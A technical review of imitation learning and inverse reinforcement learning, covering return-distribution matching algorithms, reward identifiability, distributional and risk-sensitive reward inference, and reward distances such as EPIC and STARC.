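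When the expert is Markovian, BC is the best of the four methods at every sample size, and it doesn't need the reward. This is because the running total doesn't help predict the expert's next action, and tracking it leaves less data for each case. In these small problems, a designer who doesn't know whether the expert reacts to past rewards loses little accuracy by choosing RS-BC. With 20 demonstrations of a Markovian expert, RS-BC has an error of 0.102, compared with 0.085 for BC.

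The rewards in the first three rows were multiples of 0.03, so rounding them to multiples of 0.05 caused some error, mainly for RS-KT. When the researchers repeated the test in the first row with rewards that were already multiples of 0.05, RS-KT's error after 10,000 demonstrations fell from 0.011 to 0.004, the same as RS-BC's.

Coarse rounding with θ = 0.5 made RS-KT worse than BC. This rounding turns every reward into 0, 0.5 or 1, so policies with the same rounded returns can have quite different true returns, and RS-KT can learn any of them. RS-BC also imitates the expert's actions, so its episodes tend to resemble the expert's and contain similar rounding errors.

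RS-KT's measured error in this test is 0.106. With H = 5 and θ = 0.5, this is far below both Hθ/2, which is 1.25, and the full bound of Hθ for πθ, which is 2.5. Lazzati and Metelli, however, describe the error as close to the worst case, which they give as Hθ/2 ≈ 0.2. Dividing all returns by H would reduce Hθ/2 to 0.25, but in the appendix they describe rewards between 0 and 1 and mention no such rescaling.

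Other results in the paper also suggest the returns run from 0 to 5. The sum of five independent rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.65. A histogram of 20 such sums has an average W1 error of about 0.19, close to the 0.169 the researchers measured for histograms of 20 returns in another test. If they had divided the returns by five, the error would have been about 0.04.

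The other test used 300 states, five actions and five steps to check whether RS-KT needs less data in large problems. RS-BC's error was 0.169 with 20 demonstrations and 0.166 with 10,000. This problem has about 61,000 possible combinations of step, state and running total, and 10,000 demonstrations contain only 50,000 steps, so RS-BC often has to choose an action at random. The error of the return histogram fell from 0.169 to 0.008 over the same range.

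The researchers didn't run RS-KT on the large problems because the linear program would have taken too long. They infer that its error would be at most twice the histogram's, or 0.016. This bound excludes rounding error, which can be as large as Hθ = 0.25 unless the rewards already lie on the grid. The smaller tests suggest that rounding adds much less error than that, but the large test supports only the claim that the histogram needs little data.

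The experts' action probabilities in these tests came from random functions of the history, and none of the experts was deliberately cautious or bold. The tests therefore show how well the algorithms copy a dependence on the past, but they don't measure how well the algorithms copy human attitudes to risk. Lazzati and Metelli published the paper at a machine learning conference in 2026. *Reformulating Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, a version for a workshop on financial AI, gives finance as an example of a field where people make risk-sensitive decisions. The running total should matter for an expert such as an investor who becomes cautious after a loss.

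### When the reward is unknown

Designers often have demonstrations but not the expert's reward. They can estimate the reward and give the estimate to RS-BC or RS-KT. Suppose the estimate is within x of the true reward everywhere, and the imitator's return distribution is within ε of the expert's in W1 when both are scored with the estimate. Scoring both policies with the true reward moves each distribution by at most Hx, so the true W1 error is at most ε + 2Hx. With H = 10 and x = 0.05, the error in the estimate adds at most 1, provided the imitator still computes its running total from the estimate.

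Lazzati and Metelli also consider the more ambitious goal of matching the expert's return distribution under every reward function with values between 0 and 1 at once. They first show that one set of demonstrations is enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under all these rewards. For any given reward, the estimate is again the histogram of rounded returns, and its error is at most Hθ/2 + Hc.

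Rounding reduces the infinitely many possible reward functions to at most (1 + 1/θ)ˢᴬᴴ, because a reward function has SAH entries, one for each state, action and step, and each rounded entry has at most 1 + 1/θ possible values. By the bound for a fixed policy, rounding any reward function adds at most Hθ/2 to the error, so it is enough for the histogram to be accurate under every rounded reward.

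The probability that at least one histogram is inaccurate is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual histograms. Each of these falls exponentially with N, so the required N grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions. With θ = ε/H and c = ε/(2H), half of the target goes to rounding and half to sampling, and it is enough to have

N ≥ (2H²/ε²) · (SAH · ln(1 + 1/θ) + ln(2/δ))

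The number of demonstrations is of order SAH³/ε², up to logarithms. The theorem uses θ = ε/(2H), while the proof uses θ = ε/H. Both work, and the choice affects only the logarithm. For two states, two actions, H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, there are more than 10⁴¹ rounded reward functions, yet about 19,900 demonstrations are enough for all of them. With 50 states and five actions, about 1.2 million demonstrations are enough.

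If error is measured in total variation instead, even a single known reward can require exponentially many demonstrations. Using W1 avoids this because it allows the algorithm to round.

The remaining task is to find a policy close to all these histograms. Suppose a program could find the policy with the smallest worst-case distance from them. The expert's policy is a candidate and is within ε of every histogram, so the policy the program finds must also be within ε of every histogram. By the triangle inequality, its return distribution is within 2ε of the expert's under every reward. Reducing this bound to ε takes about four times as many demonstrations.

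Nobody has written such a program. Lazzati and Metelli assume access to it as an oracle and leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find even an approximate solution. The shortcut of tracking a running total doesn't work, because the total depends on the unknown reward. Tracking the total for every possible reward would require remembering the entire history, since the total under the power-of-ten reward is enough to recover every state and action. The theorem shows that the demonstrations contain enough information, but it doesn't provide a practical way to use it.

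### A few candidate rewards, or known features

The problem is easier if the designer knows that the true reward is one of d candidates. The imitator can then track a running total for each candidate. RS-KT needs 8H² ln(2d/δ)/ε² demonstrations in this case, which grows only logarithmically with d. For H = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, going from one candidate to ten raises the number from about 2,950 to about 4,790.

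The amount of computation rises much faster, because the program must distinguish every combination of totals. With θ = ε/(4H) = 1/40, one candidate has up to 401 possible totals, and three candidates have about 64 million combinations. RS-BC also needs far more data, because it must estimate action probabilities for each combination. The bound on the data it needs grows as H⁴⁺²ᵈ/ε²⁺ᵈ, which is H¹⁰/ε⁵ for three candidates (d = 3).

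Lazzati and Metelli also sketch a version for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, where only the weights are unknown. The imitator tracks the running total of each feature. If the weights are the same at every step, the return is the weighted sum of the final totals, so matching the joint distribution of these totals matches the return distribution for any weights. If features and weights lie between −1 and 1, and rounding changes each feature by at most θ/2, then each reward changes by at most dθ/2. Using rounded features to score both the expert and the imitator therefore adds at most dHθ to the error.

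Their sketch also allows the weights to change from step to step, but the argument then fails. Suppose a single feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability at each of the first two steps, and at the third step the expert sets it to its value at the first. If the weights at the three steps are 1, 0 and 1, the expert's return is always 0 or 2.

An imitator that tracks only the feature's total has no record of which of the first two values was 1 when their total is 1. It then has to match the expert's average behavior by choosing each value half the time. Its return is 1 in a quarter of all episodes, so W1 is 0.25, even though its final feature totals have exactly the same distribution as the expert's. Tracking the feature separately at each step would solve this, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially with episode length.

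The algorithm by Wu and colleagues that learns reward distributions also works without a known reward. It compares return distributions by first-order stochastic dominance, where one distribution dominates another if it is at least as high at every quantile. The algorithm is designed to minimise violations of this ordering. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of iterations grows at most with the inverse square of the required accuracy, whereas Lazzati and Metelli bound the number of demonstrations. Wu and colleagues also test the method on synthetic data and on real data, including neurobehavioural recordings.

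## Inferring a reward accurately enough from demonstrations

If an estimated reward is within x of the expert's reward everywhere, using it adds at most 2Hx to an imitator's W1 error. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find such an estimate from the expert's behaviour, but many rewards, some of them far apart, explain the same behaviour equally well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability, and note that Ng and Russell acknowledged it in the 2000 paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning. More demonstrations of the same kind don't remove the ambiguity, so a designer who needs a small uniform error has to use other information. Matching return distributions under every possible reward would avoid having to choose one, but there is no practical algorithm for this yet.

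### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose the expert always takes the best action under a reward r. The same actions are best under 0.1r, because multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number. A policy that always returns 100 under r returns 10 under 0.1r, so the two return distributions are 90 apart. When all episodes have the same length, even a constant reward fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy optimal.

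A second change, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this changes the return over T steps by only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The potentials of all the states in between cancel.

For example, suppose an agent walks back and forth between two rooms for 200 steps without discounting, and the potential is 0 in the first room and 0.5 in the second. Shaping adds 0.5 to the reward for every step into the second room and subtracts 0.5 for every step back. The uniform error is 0.5, so the bound Hε on the change in return is 100, but the agent ends where it started and its return doesn't change. As in the earlier examples, the errors cancel, so returns can be stable without a small uniform error.

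Optimal behaviour can't show whether the uniform error is small, and it contains little information about the options the expert passed over. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under both rewards, but if A becomes unreachable, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

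Experts who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about the reward than experts who never do. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β measures how reliably the expert chooses well. The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is then β times the difference in their values. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if β is known, the behaviour determines the reward except for shaping and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing the action's average reward.

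The assumed β then sets the scale of the inferred reward. Suppose an expert picks the better of two actions 73% of the time. The inferred difference between the actions' values is about 1 if β = 1 and about 0.1 if β = 10. Both combinations fit the expert's behaviour equally well.

### Information that narrows the reward

If the learned reward is correct except for its scale and an added constant, two episodes of equal length with known true returns are enough to determine both. For example, if two episodes have learned returns of 20 and 30 and true returns of 40 and 80, the true return is four times the learned return minus 40.

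Known features help more. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features, r = w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d, where every feature lies between −1 and 1, and the estimate uses weights ŵ. Then

|r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ |w₁ − ŵ₁| + … + |w_d − ŵ_d|

for every state and action, including those that never appear in the demonstrations. With five features and an error of at most 0.0005 in each weight, ε is at most 0.0025, as in the running example. To estimate the weights separately, the designer needs demonstrations in which the features vary separately. If a driver always slows down as the gap to the next car closes, the data can't separate the value of speed from the value of distance. The bound also fails if the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

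Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, use this kind of structure with two objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency. They start with one dataset for each extreme preference and generate policies for the preferences in between. On a simulated car task, their policies covered a region of trade-offs of size 5.37, compared with 5.01 for the best existing method and 6.06 for the reference solution. This is evidence about the policies, not the inferred rewards. Their regret bound treats the two inferred rewards as the true objectives, so it leaves out any error in those rewards.

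When the features are unknown, the designer needs data from states and actions that the expert avoids. If an expert always chooses an action worth 0.9 over another action, the other action could be worth anything from 0 to 0.9. A guess of 0.45 could be wrong by as much as 0.45, 180 times the error of 0.0025 in the example above.

The expert's occasional mistakes fill this gap slowly. If the second action is worth 0 and β = 10, the expert takes it about once in 8,100 choices. Estimating the difference in value with a standard error of 0.0025 requires about 1,600 of these mistakes, or about 13 million choices. Asking the expert to rate the avoided action would take much less effort.

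Demonstrations from several environments also help. Suppose the expert maximises reward plus α times the entropy of the action choices. The reward then satisfies

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where V can be any function of the state. The behaviour therefore leaves one number free for each state. With ten states and four actions, that is ten free numbers for 40 rewards. If the expert has the same reward in a second environment with different transitions, the second environment has its own ten free numbers, but both formulas must give the same 40 rewards. This makes 40 equations with 20 unknowns. Unless the environments are too similar, only a constant added to every reward remains open. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and colleagues (2021) with showing that several environments reduce the ambiguity in this setting.

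### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Wu and colleagues' distributional inverse reinforcement learning uses only recorded demonstrations to infer a full probability distribution over rewards for each state and action. A neural network outputs the parameters of each distribution, such as the mean, spread and skew of a skew-normal distribution. Each iteration of the method has four steps.

1. Draw rewards from the current laws and add them up to get sample returns for the expert and for the learned policy.
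2. Update a second network that estimates the quantiles of the learned policy's return.
3. Improve the policy on a chosen risk measure, usually CVaR at 0.05, plus a bonus for entropy.
4. Change the reward laws to make the expert look better, with a penalty for moving away from a prior distribution.

The fourth step uses the loss

∫₀¹ max(q_π(t) − q_E(t), 0) dt

where q_π and q_E are the quantile functions of the learned policy's return and the expert's. The loss is positive only if the learned policy has a higher return than the expert at some quantile. W1 would also count quantiles where the expert is ahead.

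This loss doesn't determine the reward. Suppose every state and action has the same reward law, equal to the prior. In episodes of equal length, the expert and the learned policy then have the same return distribution, so both the loss and the penalty are zero. A reward with no information about the task therefore minimises the objective. The experiments evidently don't end at such a reward, but the convergence theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem guarantees that the average squared gradient of the objective becomes small, so the algorithm approaches a point where the objective is nearly flat. It assumes bounded rewards, reward laws that vary smoothly in W∞, exact policy updates, and a gradient bias that shrinks as the second network becomes more accurate. Wu and colleagues don't claim to recover a unique true reward. The inferred reward also depends on the prior and the chosen family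 of distributions.

Another limitation is that the estimated returns leave out the new states the learned policy's actions would lead to, because the algorithm samples those actions in states from the expert's recordings.

The first experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid with two goals. One goal has a reliable reward, while the other's reward is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1. A cautious agent gave ten demonstrations, nine of which went to the reliable goal. The method used these to find both goals and identify the one with the variable reward. A Bayesian method that matches only means missed the variance and assigned high rewards to some squares that had no reward.

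The second uses 159 recorded sequences of behaviours, such as grooming and sniffing, in freely moving mice. Wu and colleagues compared the inferred rewards with measured dopamine, a brain signal related to reward. Average inferred rewards correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3, and the skew-normal version matched the shape of the dopamine distribution better than the Bayesian method did. A correlation of 0.3 is far from uniform accuracy, and dopamine is only a proxy for what the mouse values.

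The third test used simulated robots with random penalties. The cheetah robot, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step when it exceeded a speed limit. Each method learned from ten demonstrations by a cautious expert. The table gives average returns over five runs. ValueDICE is an older method that aims at expected returns.

| Robot | Expert | Wu and colleagues | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE |
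|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,540 | 3,469 | 2,828 | 1,259 |
| Hopper | 892 | 886 | 346 | 260 |
| Walker2d | 1,478 | 1,526 | 1,321 | 798 |

On HalfCheetah, the estimated mean returns correlated with the true ones at 0.92. That correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten times too small, so it doesn't show that the estimates were on the right scale.

The designer also has to assume something about the expert's attitude to risk. On HalfCheetah, the method scored 3,540 with CVaR at 0.05 in a separate set of tests, 2,851 with CVaR at 0.9 (a measure close to the mean), and 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure.

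### Inferring the attitude to risk

In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) assume that the designer already knows the reward and infers the expert's attitude to risk instead. In their model, the expert chooses the policy with the highest average utility E[U(G)], where G is the return and U is an increasing, continuous function with U(0) = 0 and U(H) = H. U is concave if the expert is cautious and convex if the expert seeks risk.

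Such an expert may react to past rewards. In one of their examples, a person chooses between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble after collecting €1,000 but to take the €50 after collecting nothing.

Demonstrations provide information about U only when outcomes involve chance, because in a deterministic environment every increasing U gives the same optimal policies. Even with chance, a single choice constrains U only loosely. For example, if H = 10 and the expert prefers a certain return of 4 to an even gamble between 0 and 10, we can infer only that U(4) is at least 5.

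Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities that both fit the expert's behaviour in one environment may have no optimal policy in common in another, even if only the transitions or only the rewards differ. They also prove that, within the same environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility can lose at least 1 in average utility under the other. The values that the two utilities give a policy can also differ by 1.

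They also prove that demonstrations from all possible environments determine U uniquely, if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, and the designer sees every deterministic optimal policy. Economists measure utility in a similar way, by offering someone a choice between a certain return g and a lottery that pays H with probability p and otherwise 0. The person is indifferent when p = U(g)/H, so the value of p at which they switch gives U(g). The theorem requires infinitely many environments, and a finite number generally leaves a range of possible utility functions.

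With finite data, Lazzati and Metelli therefore aim for a utility U that is compatible with the expert's behaviour. They measure incompatibility by how much average utility the expert loses compared with the best policy for U, summed over N environments. Their first algorithm, CATY-UL, estimates this loss for a given U and accepts U if the loss is below a threshold. Their second, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a compatible U. It raises U at returns that the expert gets more often than the best policy for the current U does, lowers it at returns the expert gets less often, and then adjusts U so that it is increasing again.

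To test one utility to within ε, CATY-UL needs on the order of N²H²/ε² expert episodes per environment, ignoring logarithmic factors. To test many L-Lipschitz utilities with one shared set of episodes, it needs on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴. With N = 1, H = 10, L = 2 and ε = 0.5, these expressions are 400 and 640,000. As with RS-KT, neither depends on the number of states or actions, but learning the transitions requires more simulator samples in larger environments. TRACTOR-UL also needs on the order of N⁴H⁴L²/ε⁴ expert episodes per environment, and up to the same order of search steps.

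All of this assumes that the reward is correct. If every reward is off by x, the fixed-policy bound implies that the average utility of any policy changes by at most LHx, so the incompatibility in each environment changes by at most 2LHx. With H = 10 and L = 2, a reward error of 0.0125 can change the incompatibility by up to 0.5, which is the whole tolerance in the example.

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with money as the reward. Ten members' answers depended on how much they had already collected. This supports a model in which people react to past rewards, although the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

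### Distances that ignore harmless differences

The uniform error treats r and 0.1r as very different, although they have the same optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance that ignores such differences, called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

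where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. Shaping changes the first term and the averages by amounts that cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on scale or on added constants.

Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising one reward instead of the other lowers expected return by at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ). K is a coverage ratio, as in the chatbot example, between the two optimal policies' transitions and the comparison data. If the data cover all transitions uniformly, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 50 states and five actions, K can reach 12,500. If D = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is then 20,000‖R‖₂, which is too large to be useful. In their experiments,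 however, EPIC predicted how well trained policies performed.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove redistribution. For each reward, one version of their distance finds the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution, and divides that reward by its size. The distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It is 0 if the two original rewards rank all policies the same way by expected return, and 1 if they rank them in opposite order. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing the first over the second lowers expected return under the true reward by at most a constant times the distance times the range of possible expected returns. They prove a lower bound of the same form on the worst-case reduction, which EPIC lacks, so a large distance always means that some such choice would greatly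 reduce expected return.

These distances are harder to compute when the data contain few transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid of 100 squares, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, though an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC averages over transitions with unknown rewards, and shaping no longer cancels if the starting and next states in the data have different distributions. STARC's standard versions need estimates of long-run value, which take more computation. Nyanhongo and colleagues add more averages to the adjustment so that it works with more varied samples. In tests that included StarCraft II and medical records, their distance was better at grouping rewards inferred from the same agent and separating those from different agents.

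A small distance of this kind doesn't guarantee similar return distributions. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the next state, and a safe action always gives 0.4. A learned reward that gives 0.5 for the gamble in both cases differs from the true reward only by redistribution, so the STARC distance between them is 0. An agent that maximises expected return gambles under either reward. An agent that maximises CVaR at 0.05 should take the safe action, but under the learned reward it gambles, because the gamble appears to give 0.5 for certain. The table's second row assumes discounting, a fixed starting state and no final step.

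| Learned reward | Uniform error | EPIC | STARC | Effect on returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too small | Up to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | Every return is ten times too small |
| Shaping added | Can be large | 0 | 0 | Every return shifts by the same amount |
| The gamble's average instead of its outcomes | 0.5 | Above 0 | 0 | The risk disappears |
| Rewards of up to 0.001 with the opposite sign | Up to 0.002 | 1 | 1 | At most 0.002 per step |

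EPIC does lead to a weaker bound on return distributions. Rescale both adjusted rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the comparison data. Their root-mean-square difference is then exactly 2D. If a policy's coverage ratio is at most K at every step, the average gap per step is at most 2√K·D. Scoring one trajectory with both rescaled rewards gives

W1 ≤ 2√K·D/(1 − γ)

With K = 4, D = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.4 standard deviations of a single reward. Under the conditions in the table's second row, the original return distributions match to within this bound after rescaling and shifting, but the designer still has to find the right scale and shift. Like the weighted bound, this one allows large errors in rare episodes and doesn't cover policies whose behavior falls outside the data.

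Computing any of these distances requires the true reward or a trusted substitute. If a substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward in EPIC distance, and the learned reward is within 0.05 of the substitute, then by the triangle inequality the learned reward is within 0.1 of the true reward. Such a substitute is rarely available outside benchmarks.

### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

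All these methods assume a rule that connects the expert's reward to the expert's behaviour. Skalse and Abate study how sensitive the inferred reward is to small errors in that rule. They prove that the reward error stays within d for every disturbance of up to δ in the observed policy if and only if any two rewards more than d apart lead to policies more than δ apart under that rule.

With the STARC distance, no continuous rule, including Boltzmann rationality, meets this condition for any d below 1. For example, multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that rank policies in opposite order, so their distance is 1, yet a Boltzmann expert acts almost at random under both. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because a reward can meet the minimum through a large shaping term while the part that affects behaviour stays tiny.

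A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate use a three-state environment where the agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. Suppose the expert discounts by 0.8 per step, but the algorithm assumes 0.9.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to end | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.93 |
| Middle to end | 0.6 | −0.5 |
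| Value of the detour at 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Value of the detour at 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The expert values the detour at 0.48 and the direct route at 0.5. The learned reward gives the same two values at the assumed discount factor, so it explains the behaviour perfectly. But it ranks the routes wrongly at both discount factors. At 0.8, the true reward favours the direct route and the learned reward favours the detour, and at 0.9 both preferences are reversed. The largest error in a single reward is 1.1.

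Skalse and Abate prove that such errors are possible for any two different discount factors, however close, in every environment where actions affect the next state. Small errors in the assumed transitions have the same effect. The standard models are robust to a wrong β, but only because STARC ignores scale. Scale matters for return distributions, and a β ten times too large makes every inferred reward ten times too small.

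Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of these results. If the designer in the example knows that moving to the middle state has no reward of its own and that the direct route is worth 0.5, the only reward that fits is 0.533 for the last step. The error falls from 1.1 to 0.067, and the detour's undiscounted return is wrong by the same amount. But the restriction has to be true, and demonstrations alone can't establish that.

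The choice of distance also matters. Under STARC, the two tiny rewards with opposite signs are as far apart as possible, even though they change no return by more than 0.002 per step. That error can be ignored when predicting returns, but not when learning what the expert prefers. Skalse and Abate also note that their analysis is worst-case, so a method could still work for most rewards that people are likely to have.

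Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) analyse robustness using the Euclidean distance between rewards. Many of their results assume that the likelihood of the demonstrations has a single, sharply curved peak, so a small change in the data changes the estimated reward only slightly. Skalse and Abate object that real demonstrations usually fit many rewards equally well, and that it is unclear when the assumption holds.

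Experimental evidence also supports both sides. In their longer analysis, Skalse and Abate describe experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that used models of human behaviour from psychology. A wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. Better models could include a changing attitude to risk, or the human tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

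Learning both the reward and the model of the demonstrator from data is harder. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the model separately from the reward and ran into serious practical problems. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an algorithm that learns the model and the reward from the same behaviour, and prefers the simplest combination, always has degenerate solutions. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.
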